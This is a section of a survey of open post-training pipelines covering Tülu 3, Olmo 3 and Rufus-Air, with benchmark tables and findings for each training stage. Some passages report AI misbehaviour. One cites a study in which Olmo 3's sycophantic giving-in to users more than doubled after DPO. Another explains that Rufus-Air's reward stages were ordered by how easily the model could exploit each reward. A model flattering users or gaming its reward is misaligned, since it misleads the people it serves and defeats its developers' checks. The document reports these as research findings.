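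When Lambert and colleagues trained models on labels from five different judges, the choice of judge made little difference, with average scores ranging from 56.6 to 57.3. New prompts were more useful than new pairs of answers to old prompts. A set of 383,000 pairs did no better than a set of 64,000 pairs when both used the same 64,000 prompts.

In the last stage, the model gets a fixed reward for solving a mathematics problem correctly or for following an instruction such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The table shows average scores after each stage. The scores for the largest model come from a slightly different set of tests.

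| Model | SFT | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO brought most of the improvement. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval win rate from 12.4% to 33.5%, and training with verifiable rewards then added one point. Verifiable rewards helped more on the skills they targeted, raising accuracy on school mathematics from 84.3% to 87.6%. The model's safety score fell in both stages, from 93.1 to 87.2 after DPO and then to 85.5 after training with verifiable rewards.

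Small differences in these averages may be noise. When the researchers repeated the 70-billion-parameter model's supervised training with three random seeds, the averages ranged from 70.0 to 72.6.

The institute used the same three stages for OLMo 2, with base models it had trained itself. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the comparisons used answers from 20 outside models and from OLMo 2's own SFT checkpoints, and GPT-4o was again the judge. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) notes that the largest version used GRPO in the last stage, so it did not need a reward model.

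### Olmo 3: comparisons without a judge

Olmo 3 Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the reasoning in the demonstrations used to fine-tune it. For many of the programming problems, QwQ-32B made up to 16 attempts, and the developers kept those that passed tests generated by GPT-4.1. Programs also checked the answers to prompts with precise instructions.

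People contributed mainly through older material, such as prompts from real chatbot users and volunteers. The developers also tried candidate models themselves before choosing one, because benchmark scores could miss problems.

#### When imitation stops helping

The developers based the comparison stage on the delta learning result described earlier, in which weak answers were useful when paired with weaker ones. Qwen 3 32B wrote every winning answer and the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B wrote every losing one, so nobody had to judge the pairs.

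An early 7-billion-parameter SFT model averaged 70.3 on a set of tests. More supervised training on the winning answers from comparison pairs lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The developers think the winning answers were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already learned from.

#### Rewards in the last stage

The reinforcement learning stage combined verifiable rewards with AI feedback on about 105,000 prompts. A program compared mathematics answers with a reference, ran tests on code, and checked whether answers followed precise instructions. About a fifth of the prompts were general chat, for which Qwen 3 32B scored each answer from 0 to 1, sometimes using a reference answer.

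The chat prompts helped prevent over-optimization. When the developers trained only on precise instructions, the model got better at following them but worse on AlpacaEval. Mixing the domains avoided this trade-off in their tests.

The developers left out the KL penalty, as other developers of reasoning models had done, and report that this caused no over-optimization or instability. A program that checks a final answer is harder to exploit than a reward model, so keeping the policy close to its starting point matters less. They also made more of each batch useful by dropping prompts on which every sampled answer got the same reward.

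The developers trained the 7-billion-parameter model with different combinations of stages to see what each one added. The model scored 70.1 with supervised training alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added instead, and 74.1 with all three stages. Each score comes from one run.

The table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter model. The last column is for Olmo 3.1 Think, for which the developers continued the reinforcement learning.

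| Test | SFT | After DPO | After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench, precise instructions | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval, ordinary requests | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety tests | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

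Longer reinforcement learning greatly improved mathematics, safety and instruction following, but it erased all of DPO's gain on ordinary requests. The 7-billion-parameter model did not have this extended training, and its AlpacaEval score rose slightly in the last stage, from 50.6 to 52.1.

#### The version without long reasoning

The developers also made an Instruct version that answers directly. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) applies part of the same recipe to a model with a different architecture. It describes supervised training on long reasoning, then on direct answers, followed by DPO. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused the recipe with 2.1 million demonstrations and 150,000 pairs, and stopped before reinforcement learning.

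Models can learn sycophancy from preference pairs that no human judged, so annotators who like flattery are not its only possible source. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave in to users. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Training only on pairs from the large and small Qwen models raised the rate more than training only on pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

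### Rufus-Air: RLHF moves to the end

Amazon built Rufus-Air from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model with 106 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues collected no new human data. They took about 9 million demonstrations from 17 public data sets, many of them written by models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3. They computed the loss on 27 billion tokens, and three passes through the data took about 13 days on 512 GPUs, the largest single expense they could account for.

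Seven stages of reinforcement learning followed. The table shows each stage's main source of reward and one of the tests on which it was meant to improve the model's score.

| Stage | Source of reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Automatic check | GPQA, expert-level science | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | Automatic check | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Model judge with a list of criteria | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
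| General agent | Rule-based checks | Simulated customer service for a shop | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding agent | Running tests | SWE-bench Verified, real software issues | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | Model judge | BrowseComp, facts that are hard to find online | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | Reward model | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

Chang and colleagues ordered the stages mainly by how easily the model could exploit each reward. Mathematics and code came first because their checks are hard to exploit. RLHF came last to minimize the time spent training against a reward model. The exception was instruction following, which came early even though a model judged the responses. The model being trained was already fairly good at following instructions, which left little room for exploiting the judge, and the researchers saw no serious problem.

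Most of the earlier gains lasted through later training, which had undone such gains in the *ACLArena* experiments. The finished model scored 76.4 on LiveCodeBench and 76.9 on IFBench, close to its scores right after the relevant stages.

#### What the last stage did

RLHF addressed two problems that automatic checks had left unsolved. The answers had grown longer without becoming correspondingly more useful, and no earlier stage had specifically checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent content.

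Chang and colleagues use "RLHF" for training against any learned reward model. To train Rufus-Air, they used an existing public reward model to score the policy's new answers to 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set, but they did not train on the crowdworkers' choices in that data set. Human judgement could have influenced Rufus-Air only through the data used to train its public components.

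The choice of prompts affected the results. With prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while performance on science and instruction following got worse, apparently because the reward model could not reliably score such complex requests. An unfiltered version of HH-RLHF made coding performance worse. With the filtered prompts, scores on the other tests that the researchers monitored during this stage moved by at most 1.3 points.

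Even so, Rufus-Air's creative writing remained below that of the official GLM-4.5-Air, which scored 60.3 on the same test. A language model judged the writing. The researchers did not publish a creative writing score from before the search stage, so it is unclear whether the supervised stage or the later training caused the weakness. They also say that some of their conclusions come from experience with the training runs rather than full controlled comparisons.

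### Supervised training after reinforcement learning

Some pipelines put a supervised stage after reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models. Three of them, including the largest (375 billion parameters), went through reinforcement learning before supervised fine-tuning. Two others had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and the smallest had no supervised fine-tuning at this stage. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 generated most of the tasks and most of the demonstrations.

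In *Limite 1B* (2026), the model first learns from a teacher model's outputs and goes through a short DPO run, then alternates between reinforcement learning and short supervised stages. The developers use the supervised stages to introduce particular abilities, such as reasoning for up to 131,000 tokens, and reinforcement learning to sharpen them.

A supervised stage after reinforcement learning could overwrite what the model has just learned, so *Limite 1B* averaged the model's weights from before and after that stage. Meta also averaged models at each stage of Llama 3.1's training, and the final SFT version of Olmo 3 Think combined two training runs. Lambert and colleagues tried averaging for Tülu 3 but found it no better than keeping the best single run.

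Zhao and colleagues call this kind of step "behavioral consolidation", meaning one that preserves useful behaviour or passes it from one stage or model to another. This definition also covers Llama 2's use of the largest model's answers to train the smaller ones, and its reuse of earlier versions' answers after the model lost its skill at rhyming.

### Why some reasoning and agent pipelines skip comparisons

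Many open reasoning models were trained without a comparison stage. *Olmo 3* gives OpenThoughts3 and s1 as examples, both trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and explains that developers had mostly seen preference training as a way to match human values and tastes. Developers who only wanted a model to solve harder problems had less reason to use it.

For many of these problems, a program can also check the result, for instance by running tests, more reliably than a person can compare two attempts. An annotator might miss an error deep in a long solution or be swayed by a confident tone.

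Length is another obstacle to human comparison. Olmo 3 Think's answers during reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000 tokens, or very roughly 7,500 words. At 250 words a minute, an annotator would need about an hour to read two answers. Agents can take dozens of steps with outside tools, so an annotator judging them might also have to read the tools' results.

AI feedback spares people the time of reading answers, but it has other limits. The method behind Tülu 3's comparisons needs answers from many different models, but few reasoning models had made their full chains of reasoning public when the Allen Institute for AI built Olmo 3. Chang and colleagues left agent tasks and complex instructions out of their RLHF stage because the reward model could not assess them reliably.

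Skipping the stage may still lead to worse results. In Olmo 3's tests, reinforcement learning worked better after DPO than straight after supervised training, and Rufus-Air's answers to open-ended requests improved considerably with RLHF. These results suggest that training on relative quality can help even when most tasks are checked automatically. They don't show that the developers needed new human comparisons, since neither pipeline collected any.

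### What closed laboratories have disclosed

Much less is known about the leading closed models. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data. Chang and colleagues complain that reports on models with public weights also often leave out details another team would need to repeat the training.

OpenAI's most complete account is still the InstructGPT paper from 2022, and Anthropic described its models in detail the same year. Their later accounts of GPT-4o's rewards and Claude 2's reward model omit most of the information in the table at the start of this section, including the number of demonstrations and comparisons, the share that came from people, and the number of rounds. Lambert's remark that leading developers see human comparisons as a competitive advantage suggests that these developers still buy them.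 No one outside the companies knows how much those comparisons add to AI feedback and verifiable rewards in the strongest current models.
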